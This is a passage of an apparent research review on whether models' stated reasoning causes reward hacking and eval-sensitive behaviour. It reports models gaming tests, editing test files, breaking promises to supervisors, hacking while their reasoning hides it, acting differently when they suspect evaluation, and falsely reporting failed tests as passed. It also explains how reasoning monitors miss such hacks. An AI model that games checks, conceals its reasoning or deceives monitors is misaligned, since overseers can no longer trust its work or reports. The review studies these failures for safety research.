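Another reason for caution is that the models rarely misbehaved on the safety and alignment benchmarks. The researchers used the models as released, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). If a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time when it doesn't mention a test, even a remark that eliminated them all would shift the results by only two percentage points, with an ω of 0.14. The flat alignment results are therefore weak evidence that remarks about testing can't improve behaviour.

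Effects are much larger where unsafe answers are common. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a role-play jailbreak and began each model's reasoning with a fixed statement that it was being evaluated. The share of safe answers rose by an average of 33 percentage points across 17 models. For QwQ-32B, it rose from 9% to 98%.

However, that experiment can't show what ordinary remarks do. The statement came at the start of the trace, which was also the more effective position in the eight-model study. Fan and colleagues report no comparison with an unrelated opening sentence, so some of the 33 points could come from disturbing the jailbreak.

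Answers can vary more on moral dilemmas and political statements, and removing the remarks had little effect there either. But it's less obvious why suspecting a test would make a model prefer a utilitarian answer to a rule-based one. None of the four benchmarks has both frequent misbehaviour and a clear reason to expect the remarks to change it.

### The contrary result for Kimi K2.5

A parallel study by Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom reached a different conclusion. They tested Kimi K2.5 on Fortress, a set of harmful requests about national security and public safety, many of them written in the style of jailbreaks. According to a summary in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026), they sampled continuations from just before and just after the remark about being tested, and found that the remark itself changed how often the model complied. The study's title, *Verbalized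 Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, implies that the remark made compliance less frequent, but the summary doesn't give the size of the effect.

Kimi K2.5 was also one of the eight models in the other study, where its safety results barely changed, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. The benchmark is a more likely explanation. Fortress requests get harmful answers from models more often than plain requests do, so there are more harmful answers that a remark about being tested could prevent. The UK AI Security Institute found that Kimi K2.5 was about as likely to commit blackmail whether or not it mentioned being tested, so Kimi's Fortress result may apply only to requests that a model can simply refuse.

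A single cut normally understates an idea's importance because the model can restate the idea afterward, so a positive result from before-and-after sampling is more convincing than a null one. Zhuang and Aranguri repeated the test on Qwen3-32B with 44 Fortress prompts, separating remarks that the user was testing the model's abilities from remarks that the user was testing its limits. After the cut, 66% of continuations produced a remark of the same kind again, more than half of these in the first sentence.

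The table shows how often Qwen3-32B refused. The first two columns of rates are weighted averages of the figures that Zhuang and Aranguri publish.

| Kind of remark | From just after the remark | From just before it, all continuations | Remark returned | Remark stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing abilities | 45.5% | 45.7% | 54.0% | 32.9% |
| Testing limits | 74.6% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 67.2% |

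Cutting remarks about abilities made almost no difference to refusals overall, although comparing the first column with the last suggests that such a remark raises them by 12.6 points. The two results probably differ because continuations that avoid the remark were already less likely to end in a refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri draw no causal conclusion from these figures for much the same reason.

The earlier formula for the effect of a single cut, (1 − *r*) × *D*, gives another estimate of *D*. For remarks about limits, the share that returned, *r*, is 0.69 and the effect of the cut is 1.1 points, so *D* is about 3.6 points. For remarks about abilities, *D* is about half a point in the other direction. Both estimates are small, and neither is precise because there were only 44 prompts.

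The eight-model study's removal procedure also kept only continuations without the remark. If the same selection occurred there, it would have exaggerated the remark's importance on the safety benchmark. The measured effects were still small, which makes them more convincing.

Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted remarks about being tested into Qwen3-32B traces that had none, using 52 prompts and 50 continuations for each. The original traces, one per prompt, had ended in refusal 42.3% of the time. The model refused 58.7% of the time after a plain remark that the user might be testing it, 70.7% after a sentence suggesting that the user was testing its ability to refuse, and 48.8% after one about its ability to follow complex instructions.

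The gap between the first two sentences shows that wording matters a lot, and that averaging over all "test" remarks can hide this effect. But a sentence about the ability to refuse comes close to telling the model what to do. The rise above 42.3% is harder to interpret, because the experiment had no unrelated sentence for comparison and every inserted sentence began with "Wait", a word that can change a model's reasoning by itself. Qwen3-32B showed the largest change in safety in the eight-model study, so other models may well respond less.

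### From remarks about tests to remarks about checkers

The main control can be applied directly to reward hacks. A researcher can cut a hacker's trace just before the first exploit-acknowledging statement, resample until the statement does not reappear, and compare the hack rate in these continuations with the rate in continuations that start just after the statement. Trained reward hackers often hack at intermediate rates, so the researcher could also avoid having almost no bad behaviour to prevent.

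The small effects don't carry over so easily to reward hacks. A model can refuse a request or state a political opinion without the remark "This may be a test", but "the tests only check three inputs" contains a fact that the hack uses. I therefore expect removal to affect hacks more than these benchmarks, at least when the statement reports a discovery. Admissions such as "Let's hack" are more like remarks about being tested, and like the self-preservation remarks that also had little effect in the blackmail experiment.

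Keeping only continuations without the statement is also likely to cause more bias for hacks. A model can refuse a request without mentioning a test, but it can hardly plan to return three stored answers without mentioning the three inputs. A filter that rejects any mention of the gap would therefore discard many hacks, while one that rejects only admissions and justifications would discard far fewer.

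Remarks about being tested and remarks about an exploit also involve different beliefs. OpenAI treats awareness of an alignment test as one kind of reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario. A model can notice that a checker is weak while believing that the task is real, in which case its remark is about what will earn a good score. Evidence about whether models act on a suspicion of being tested doesn't settle whether they act on a belief about what will earn a good score.

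## Do models hack without stating the exploit?

Models sometimes hack without writing any exploit-acknowledging statement, so hacks in general don't require one, but a particular hack may still depend on the statement in its trace. For example, a model might hack one task by adding a line that ends the test run early, without ever commenting on it, but find the exploit in another task only by reasoning through the checking script. The first hack doesn't show that the model would still have hacked the second task if someone had deleted that reasoning.

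For the same reason, the share of hacks that follow a statement of the exploit is only an upper limit on the share that depend on one. If 72% of hacks follow a statement, at most 72% depend on one, and possibly none do.

### How often hacks go unmentioned

In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of hacks by models with visible reasoning had an explicit rationale, and the other 28% had none. The benchmark's rules identified hacks from commands, file accesses and outputs, so they could catch a hack even if the trace never mentioned it. A manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs found three false alarms and no missed hacks.

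The 28% is a rough estimate of the share of hacks that were silent, because a trace without a rationale might still mention the gap in passing. The number of hacks was also small. DeepSeek-R1-Zero hacked most often, in 13.9% of attempts, but the published confidence interval implies about 270 attempts, or fewer than 40 hacks. If the 72% were based on 100 hacks, its 95% interval would run from about 63% to 81%.

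The share of hacks that a model openly acknowledges in its reasoning varies widely with how it learned about the exploit. Hu and colleagues trained four small models by reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Some versions had prompts that described the three tricks for fooling the tests. Others were first trained on about 47,000 made-up documents that described the tricks as misaligned behaviour, and their prompts didn't mention hacking. A judge then read the reasoning behind each confirmed hack, and the table gives the share of hacks that the reasoning openly acknowledged.

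| Model | Prompt asks for hacks | Prompt forbids hacks | Learned from documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0% | 0.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.7% | 0.0% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3% | 88.6% | 0.0% |

Gemma acknowledged most of its hacks even when the prompt forbade them, but none after learning the tricks from documents. The Qwen models showed the reverse pattern. So how often models state their hacks depends on both the model and the setup. The last column is probably the most relevant to ordinary training, because the model there can't simply repeat a description of the trick from its prompt.

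Models sometimes mentioned the exploit without acknowledging it as one. When the prompt forbade hacking, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B left the trick out of its reasoning in 78% of hacks and presented it as legitimate or preventive in the other 22%. After training on the documents, though, Llama and Gemma nearly always left it out. The prompt in that condition included an instruction to reason briefly, which may have encouraged omissions. The judge may also have overcounted concealment somewhat. It labelled 30% of hacks by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as hidden or disguised, while a human who read a sample of 150 labelled 24% that way.

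Anthropic reported a similar gap in 2025. According to a summary in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, the prompt leaked the expected answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model made up other reasons for choosing it. Reinforcement learning on outcomes slightly raised the share of traces that mentioned the leak, but the share soon levelled off.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* describes comparable results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. In one task, half the questions included a hint at a wrong answer, and only that answer earned reward on those questions. In another, the model earned reward for agreeing with a user's delusional idea only if the user's history showed trust in AI. Models that learned to hack often stated the strategy inconsistently, and in the second task their reasoning rarely explained why they agreed with some users and not others. The researchers chose hacks that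 need no reasoning, and say their conclusions don't extend to more complex ones.

Before any training, the model also often mentioned the hint, whether or not it then used it. A mention of an exploit is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on it, and silence is also weak evidence that it didn't.

### Why some trained models stop mentioning the hack

Experiments at the UK AI Security Institute suggest that a common part of training can lead models to hack in ways their reasoning doesn't reflect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models on programming-contest problems, with the same three tricks available and described in the prompt. The models earned four points for passing the tests and one for formatting their reasoning correctly. Most of them learned to hack, even though the prompt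 included a request not to use the tricks and stressed that their reasoning must match their output.

Golechha and colleagues compared two training runs of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. The runs had similar hack rates, but only one included a strong KL penalty, which lowers a model's score the further its writing drifts from what the original model would have written. In the run with the penalty, the reasoning matched the output much less often. Typically, the model tried to solve the problem in its reasoning and then submitted a hack.

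Two runs could differ by chance, so the team did more runs in June 2026. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model from three random seeds, with and without the penalty, and the penalty consistently produced more mismatches between the reasoning and the output. For Qwen-2.5-32B, with one seed, the mismatch rate was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

The penalty works token by token. If the model in training writes a token with probability *p* and the original model would have written it with probability *q*, the token costs

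*β* × ln(*p*/*q*),

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty, here 0.02. Suppose the original model would announce a hack in one attempt in a thousand, and the trained model almost always does. The announcement then costs about 0.02 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.14 points. That is little compared with the four points for passing the tests, but a silent hack earns the same four points. (The comparison is rough, because the training algorithm rescales rewards.)

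The penalty also applies to the code, and the original model would probably assign a lower probability to a hack after honest-looking reasoning than after reasoning that announces it. Silent hacking therefore reduces the total penalty only if it lowers the penalty on the reasoning by more than it raises the penalty on the code. The team found that the reasoning had drifted much less from the original model in the run with mismatched reasoning, which fits this explanation.

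Their account of when the reasoning and the hack stay together has two conditions:

| Does the model need to reason to carry out the hack? | Is there a KL penalty on the reasoning? | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | States the hack, because attempts without that reasoning fail |
| No | Yes | Returns to the original model's honest-looking reasoning |
| No | No | States the hack by default, but may drift |

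To see how often the first condition holds, the team switched off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini and gave them several sets of tasks with known exploits. The models could almost always come up with the exploits. The test measured ability, and the team says that safety-trained models would not usually use these exploits. Still, deleting a statement that reports such an exploit probably wouldn't stop a model inclined to use it from finding it again.

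More complicated exploits do seem to show up in the model's written reasoning. In an experiment in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, the prompt gave away the answer to a maths problem either directly or as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. A 72-billion-parameter monitor caught hacks that used the more complicated hints but missed those that used the direct one. The model had to write out the calculation to use the hint, so deleting that text would remove part of the hack.

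The team also tried to make the model's reasoning match its hacks again. Applying the KL penalty only to the code roughly halved the mismatches. Subtracting half a point whenever a judge found a mismatch almost eliminated them, even though a successful hack still earned four points. So a fairly small incentive can determine whether a model mentions a hack, while the model continues to hack.

This account doesn't explain why Qwen's reasoning was mismatched 70% of the time without any penalty, when the table predicts that it should state its hacks by default. The team suggests that earlier training on correct solutions gave Qwen a strong habit of honest-looking reasoning. Removing the KL penalty on reasoning halved the mismatches but didn't end them, which suggests that the penalty wasn't the only cause. The same three tricks also worked on every problem, so the models could memorise them,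 which would be much harder with varied exploits. It is not publicly known whether leading companies use a KL penalty on reasoning.

A model can also seem to hack without stating the exploit because the researcher has read only part of its reasoning. The team found that its GPT-OSS models had learned to write two consecutive reasoning traces and described the hack in only one of them. A deletion test on such a model would have to cover both traces.

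These results don't show what would happen if someone deleted the statement from a model that still makes one. As with OpenAI's penalty, the models had many rounds of training to learn to hack silently. Models trained with and without the KL penalty may also differ in other ways. In separate tests, models whose reasoning matched their hacks behaved badly about three times as often as models that hacked silently.

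### Cutting the trace and forcing an answer

TRACE, the detection method in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, looks for silent hacks by measuring how much of its reasoning a model needs. It works in five steps:

1. Take a complete trace for a problem.
2. Cut it at increasing fractions of its length.
3. After each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so the model has to answer immediately.
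4. Find the average reward of these forced answers. In maths, the researchers sampled five answers per cut. In coding, they took one and used the fraction of tests it passed.
5. Plot the average reward against the fraction of the trace kept, and measure the area under the curve.

If *R*(*f*) is the average reward after keeping a fraction *f* of the trace, the score is

TRACE = ∫₀¹ *R*(*f*) d*f*.

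A model scores 0.9 if it goes from no reward to full reward a tenth of the way through its trace, and 0.1 if it does so nine-tenths of the way through. The method flags a response as a hack if its score is above the same model's average before reinforcement learning, on the assumption that the original model didn't hack.

One problem was to count the irregular triangles that can be formed from a cube's corners. The correct answer, 24, appeared before the question, where it looked like a problem number. In its full trace, the model first reached a wrong result and then seemed to correct itself to 24. But it could already give 24 when forced to answer early. The apparent correction was a rationalization, or at least the model didn't need it to find the answer.

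Another set of hacks exploited a loophole in the reward program rather than leaked answers. The program accepted any negative number, so models learned to work through a problem normally and put a minus sign in front of the result. When forced to answer early, they also gave negative numbers. Their reasoning looked like ordinary maths, so a researcher would find no statement of the exploit to delete.

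The researchers compared TRACE with monitors that read the whole trace, using the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1 in maths and the monitor about 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. Across the main experiments, they report that TRACE beat the strongest monitor by more than 65% in maths and more than 30% in coding. Their loopholes were artificial and usually simple, so these results may not apply to hacks that agents find themselves.

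TRACE can also serve as a rough deletion test, because cutting the reasoning before an exploit-acknowledging statement removes the statement and everything after it. If the model is forced to answer at that point and still exploits the loophole, it can hack without writing the statement. As before, replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one can rule out cases where the early answer was simply correct.

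However, forcing an answer changes the choice the model faces. In the Roman numerals example, suppose the model has read the test file but hasn't worked out a conversion method. If it has to submit code immediately, three stored answers may be the only passing code it can write. If allowed to continue, it might have solved the problem honestly. The forced answer shows that the model could hack but not that it had chosen to, so the test can make a statement seem less important than it was.

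The error can also go the other way. A hack that takes several commands or a long piece of code may fail if the model has no room to plan it, so the hack rate could be low at early cuts even if the statement made no difference. For complex loopholes, the TRACE paper suggests telling the model to wrap up its reasoning instead of answering at once. That would reduce the problem, but the instruction to hurry might encourage a shortcut. Resampling avoids both problems.

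Early answers are also less informative when there are few options. With four, a forced guess is right a quarter of the time, wherever the reasoning is cut off. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) counts guessing without correct reasoning as a form of silent hacking, in which the model exploits the small number of options without having to notice a flaw in the checker. The TRACE researchers similarly observed that models relied less on their reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles.

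*Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) adapts the method to work without a reward. It compares each forced early answer with the model's eventual answer. The researchers ran grade-school maths problems with and without the correct answer as a hint, and could detect from the early answers that the hint had fixed the model's answer. For reward hacks, this comparison could help locate the commitment point, the place in a trace after which the hack rate is close to its final value. A statement acknowledging the exploit after that point can't have done much to cause the hack. But forced answers could place the commitment point too early, for the same reason that they can exaggerate silent hacking.

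### Reasoning that has outlived its use

Some statements may stay in a model's traces after they stop helping it earn reward. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* compares such text to vestigial organs. Early in training, a model that writes "I'll make the tests exit early" is more likely to do so and pass, so training reinforces the sentence. Eventually the model may learn to write the hack regardless of what its trace contains. The sentence then neither raises nor lowers the reward, so training doesn't remove it.

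*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that training doesn't reward a model for making its answer depend on its reasoning. A vestigial statement might correctly describe the exploit and why the model learned to use it, yet have no effect on the hack that follows.

The main experiment behind the idea is in *Do models say what they learn?*, which describes training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on loan applications from made-up applicants with attributes such as age, nationality and income. A hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians, determined the reward. The model learned the rule but usually wrote about other things in its reasoning. When it reasoned first, it followed the rule 99.5% of the time. When forced to give a recommendation immediately, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original prompt and 81.3% under a prompt that didn't ask for analysis.

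*Vestigial reasoning in RL* concludes that the model mostly didn't need its reasoning and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. The improvement under the second prompt supports that explanation for part of the drop. But errors still rose from 0.5% to almost 19%, so the conclusion seems too strong. If half the applicants qualified, guessing would score 50%, and the reasoning could account for more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

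Across different rules in the loan experiments, training also tended to increase mentions of an attribute if they had accompanied correct answers before training, and to reduce them if they had accompanied wrong ones. For example, a model that mentioned income would tend to decide correctly under a rule that approved applicants with positive net income, but would usually decide wrongly under the opposite rule. This suggests that exploit-acknowledging statements should spread when traces that contain them are more likely to earn reward, whether or not the model still needs them by the end of training.

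If that is right, deleting the statement should lower the hack rate a lot early in training and less later. Researchers could check this by running the same deletion test on copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Testing only the finished model could show no dependence even if the statement had been essential when the model first learned the hack.

Honest-looking reasoning can be vestigial too. After OpenAI penalised a model for mentioning its cheating, the model wrote long attempts to solve the problem before hacking. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests that these attempts had once helped the model solve problems and that training had given it no reason to drop them. If so, the model wasn't necessarily writing them to deceive the monitor.

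Two informal experiments removed the entire reasoning trace. The first used a model released by the UK AI Security Institute team, apparently one that hacked without stating the exploit. When it had to answer without reasoning, it hacked in all 20 samples, which is compatible with a true rate of about 83% or higher. It could no longer solve the problems, but it still wrote the exploit correctly. In the second, a model filing expense claims had learned to inflate the amounts while its reasoning looked innocent, and it still inflated them when the reasoning was deleted. The experimenter had also tried and failed to train a model whose misbehaviour both required planning and evaded the monitor.

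These results are strong evidence that some trained models can hack without any reasoning. They are weaker evidence on whether hacks depend on exploit-acknowledging statements, because the deleted traces apparently contained none. Deleting the reasoning of a model that openly plans its hacks would be more informative, particularly if its exploits varied from task to task.

Vestigial statements may also be less common in models whose training penalises long answers. One reader of *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argued that a length penalty would remove most text that doesn't help, and the author agreed that it probably would. In one TRACE experiment, where any program containing the word "else" earned full reward, the smallest model stopped writing any reasoning.

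## If the hack survives, could an unstated belief be driving it?

If a model still hacks after a researcher has kept an exploit-acknowledging statement out of its trace, it didn't need to write the statement to hack. But deleting the statement doesn't remove the belief it expresses, so the model may still have acted on that belief.

To find out whether the belief matters, one has to change the belief. For the belief that passing these tests is what earns reward, the effect is

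*B* = P(hack | the model believes it) − P(hack | the model believes the opposite).

If *B*, the effect of changing the belief, is 60 points and *D*, the effect of removing the statement, is zero, the belief can drive the hack without the statement. If both are large, the belief may work through the statement. A large *B* alone can't distinguish these cases, because a model with a different belief also writes a different trace, and the new text could be changing its behaviour. In 2026, several groups changed models' beliefs or internal states, but none also deleted the matching statements.

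### Awareness of a grader that stays out of the text

While training the model released as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes seemed aware of how it would be graded. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for the two releases describes a search for this awareness inside the model. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the model's activations at one token into a plain English description. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each coding episode, and a judge looked for descriptions that mentioned a grader.

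The tool found grader awareness mainly in environments that Anthropic considered at high risk of "grader hacking", in which a model exploits another model that grades its work. Most of its descriptions only noted that a grader existed, but some suggested that the model was considering how the grader would interpret its actions. The model almost never wrote any of this down. A monitor that read the model's reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the tool did, although both measures rose over training.

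The size of that gap is uncertain because the monitor searched for something narrower, references to guidelines or instructions that the task didn't contain, and because the tool's output is sometimes made up. Anthropic therefore checked the tool's results with probes, which measure how closely activations match a chosen pattern. The probes gave higher readings in the episodes the tool had flagged. Another method, which breaks activations into separate features, didn't detect the awareness.

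The researchers then tried suppressing the awareness. They compared the model's activations on "The Assistant is writing code:" with those on versions that mentioned being graded or exploiting a judge, and used the difference to steer the model away from such thoughts as it worked. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour in these environments also fell, and it fell most when the researchers used the most specific description of exploiting a judge. They noticed little change in the solutions but didn't measure it.

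So unstated awareness can affect a model's behaviour. But this experiment changed how the model presented its work, and nobody counted hacks. It also used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released, and Anthropic warns that the results could differ significantly. The experiment provides almost no evidence about exploit-acknowledging statements, because most of these episodes had no remarks about the grader that could be deleted.

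Steering the model *towards* grader awareness and looking for more exploitative behaviour would be more relevant to hacking. Anthropic mentions this experiment but did not report running it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, doesn't report it either in its sections on grader awareness, reward hacking and the model's internals.

The September card shows that models now often state this awareness. At the start of its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader that the prompt hadn't in most of the longer agentic coding episodes, and the rate changed little during training. Yet cheating earned a reward in only about 0.06% of episodes in a large family of coding environments. Thinking about a grader therefore seldom leads to a successful hack, though it might still make an attempt more likely. The judge flagged attempts in roughly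 a fifth of episodes on a shared set of environments, so a deletion test would have room to detect either a rise or a fall in attempts.

Anthropic also used the tool to compare the model's stated reasons with its internal ones. In one episode, Mythos 5 found the reference solution in a project's history, which the task did not forbid it to consult. It acknowledged the reference in its reasoning, used it, and justified the choice partly by saying that a name was concise. At that point, the tool's output described reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice". In some transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1, the model debated a harmful action at length, although the tool's output suggested that it had already decided to take it.

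These descriptions of the model's activations suggest rationalization, but they can't show what the model would have done without the justification. Newer results have the same problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge reviewing Mythos 5.2's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

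### Training two copies to believe opposite things

A belief about the grader can seem unstated when the model's reasoning expresses it in unfamiliar words. OpenAI's study of o3 found that the model's vocabulary for "metagaming", which is reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside a scenario, changed during training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to outside oversight, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to spot them. A filter that deleted only sentences containing "grader" or "reward" would have missed sentences that used these words instead.

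It can also be unclear why such reasoning disappears. In a test where the model could falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at a late training checkpoint to 2.7% in the deployed o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing about oversight, and OpenAI could not yet tell which.

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which presents a method that doesn't rely on the model's stated reasoning. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They don't rely on stated reasoning because a model can act on a belief about its grader without putting it into words, and because reasoning about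 the grader often doesn't correspond clearly to the final action.

They provide some evidence for the first reason themselves. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without reasoning about a grader.

To change the model's beliefs, the researchers trained it on thousands of made-up articles, memos and other documents written as though a claim were true. Stating the claim in the prompt would have been easier, but the model might have disbelieved it, or recognised a test and tried to give the evaluator the desired answer. In a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents'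 behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of rollouts, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one environment. Fable 5.2 might have believed that someone was watching, or treated the line as a hint not to cheat.

Højmark and colleagues first tried planting one belief at a time, but the effects spilled over. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The final method therefore sets the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature *f*, such as compact list comprehensions in Python code, while the developer prefers the alternative, explicit loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

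gap = *R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers not-*f*) − *R*(*G* prefers not-*f*, *D* prefers *f*).

*G* is the grader, *D* is the developer (not the dependence measure *D*), and *R* is the share of outputs with feature *f*. A positive gap means the model favors the grader over the developer. Before averaging over several tasks, the researchers convert each rate *r* to log-odds, ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

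They applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

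They also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often the model then broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Before the belief training, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the belief that finishing was rewarded added little, while the belief that honesty was rewarded removed most of the promise-breaking. For reward hacks, this would suggest checking whether a model stops hacking when it no longer expects to be rewarded for it.

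More direct evidence about reward hacks comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the unit-test files. For list comprehensions on short Python tasks, the average gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The planted documents never mentioned editing tests, so the hacking models seem to have learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

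But the 86 points measure how often the model wrote list comprehensions, not whether it would stop editing tests if it believed the grader penalised this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, notes that a model can hack out of a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. To measure *B* for reward hacks, researchers could write documents about whether graders reward or penalise edited tests, then count the edits.

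One reader objected that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and that such training might have made them give more weight to the developer. The reader also found a leadership policy on loops or quotation marks rather odd, and a model might discount the policy for that reason. This could well inflate the gap at any one checkpoint, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew, since every checkpoint learned from the same documents. The original gpt-oss-120b also favoured the grader by 33 points despite its safety training.

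A small gap would be harder to interpret than a large one. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked, and in some environments the models rarely recalled what they had learned. If a belief experiment on a new model shows no effect, it may have failed to change the belief in a way that affects the task.

The experiment also leaves open whether writing the belief down matters. In one trace from the late checkpoint, the model recalled the leadership's demand for honesty, worked out that the grader would run unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. The planted belief may have affected the action directly, or only because the model wrote it down. Resampling with the recollection kept out could distinguish the two possibilities. If the model still broke its promise in about 87% of rollouts, the belief would not need to appear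 in the text to affect the action.

### The sense that a task is going badly

An internal state other than a belief about the grader may also drive a hack. Anthropic's interpretability team reported in April 2026 that a representation of desperation inside a model increases reward hacking. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey et al., 2026) reports that hacks driven by desperation can leave no emotional trace in the text. There would then be no emotional remarks to delete, but the text could still contain a calm statement acknowledging the exploit.

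Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues studied a related state, the sense that a task is going badly. They had three models write stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code, going well or badly. None of the stories involved hacking. They took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of story as a direction they could measure or steer along.

They used it on coding tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution can pass. In Qwen3.6-27B, the "going badly" signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before a hack. It rose by only 0.2 percentage points in runs without a hack. After the model edited the tests, the signal fell to nearly the level seen on solvable tasks.

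Steering showed that the state could affect hacking. The table gives the hack rates; the strength of the steering differs between models.

| Model and task | Unsteered | State suppressed | State amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first impossible task | 97% | 39% | Not reported |
| Qwen3.6-27B, second impossible task | 41% | Not reported | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B, impossible task | 42% | 20% | 56% |
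| GPT-OSS-20B, solvable problems with a forbidden answer function | 18.7% | 4.0% | 16.5% |

This state may not account for all of the fall from 97% to 39%, since steering against nostalgia, an unrelated emotion, lowered the rate to 83%. A random direction had no effect. Suppressing desperation lowered the rate to 64%, so the broader state seems to matter more than desperation alone, at least in Qwen.

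Stronger suppression eliminated the hacks but made the model unreliable. In 13 of 20 runs, Qwen repeatedly reported that a test had passed when the output showed it had failed. A researcher who looked only at the hack rate would have considered the suppression a complete success.

The milder steering is more informative about statements. Qwen recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy whether its hack rate was 39% or 97%, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer when the state was suppressed. So recognising the flaw was not enough to make it hack, and the internal state strongly affected what it did next. The recognition may still have been necessary, since nobody removed it, and a model that hadn't noticed the contradiction might have had no reason to edit the tests.

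Amplifying the state did change other parts of the text. Qwen wrote more about frustration and failure, including remarks that it had been going in circles. As in the earlier steering experiments, those remarks could have contributed to the hacks, or the state could have produced both.

The "going badly" direction is also only partly a belief about the task. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split it into two parts, one that overlapped with representations of emotions and one that mostly concerned the state of the task. Suppressing the emotional part lowered Qwen's hack rate from 97% to 33%, while suppressing the other part lowered it only to 70%. If an unstated cause sustains a hack after the statement is removed, that cause may therefore be more like a mood than a hidden plan.

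Natural variation in this state probably accounts for only some ordinary hacks, because the steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise before a hack. In GPT-OSS, the state was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that hacked. It also made no difference to Gemma in a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work. The instructions there were ambiguous, and Gemma's reasoning gave no clear sign that it thought copying was wrong. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the state drives only hacks that the model knows are forbidden. If so, an admission of cheating could help identify the hacks that depend on this state, even if deleting the admission changed nothing.

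## What can make the test mislead, and how should it be designed?

Besides being misled by unstated beliefs, a deletion test can also mislead if the deleted idea survives elsewhere in the text or if the edit itself has other effects. These problems are easiest to see on concrete tasks. A benchmark of impossible coding problems works well because every pass is a hack.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests for problems from two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. A "one-off" alteration changes the expected answer in a single test. A "conflicting" alteration keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different answer, so the same function call might have to return both 2 and 3. The prompt includes instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so a model can pass only by cheating. There are 103 tasks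 of each kind based on LiveCodeBench, which contains programming-contest problems, and 349 of each kind based on SWE-bench, which contains repairs to real software.

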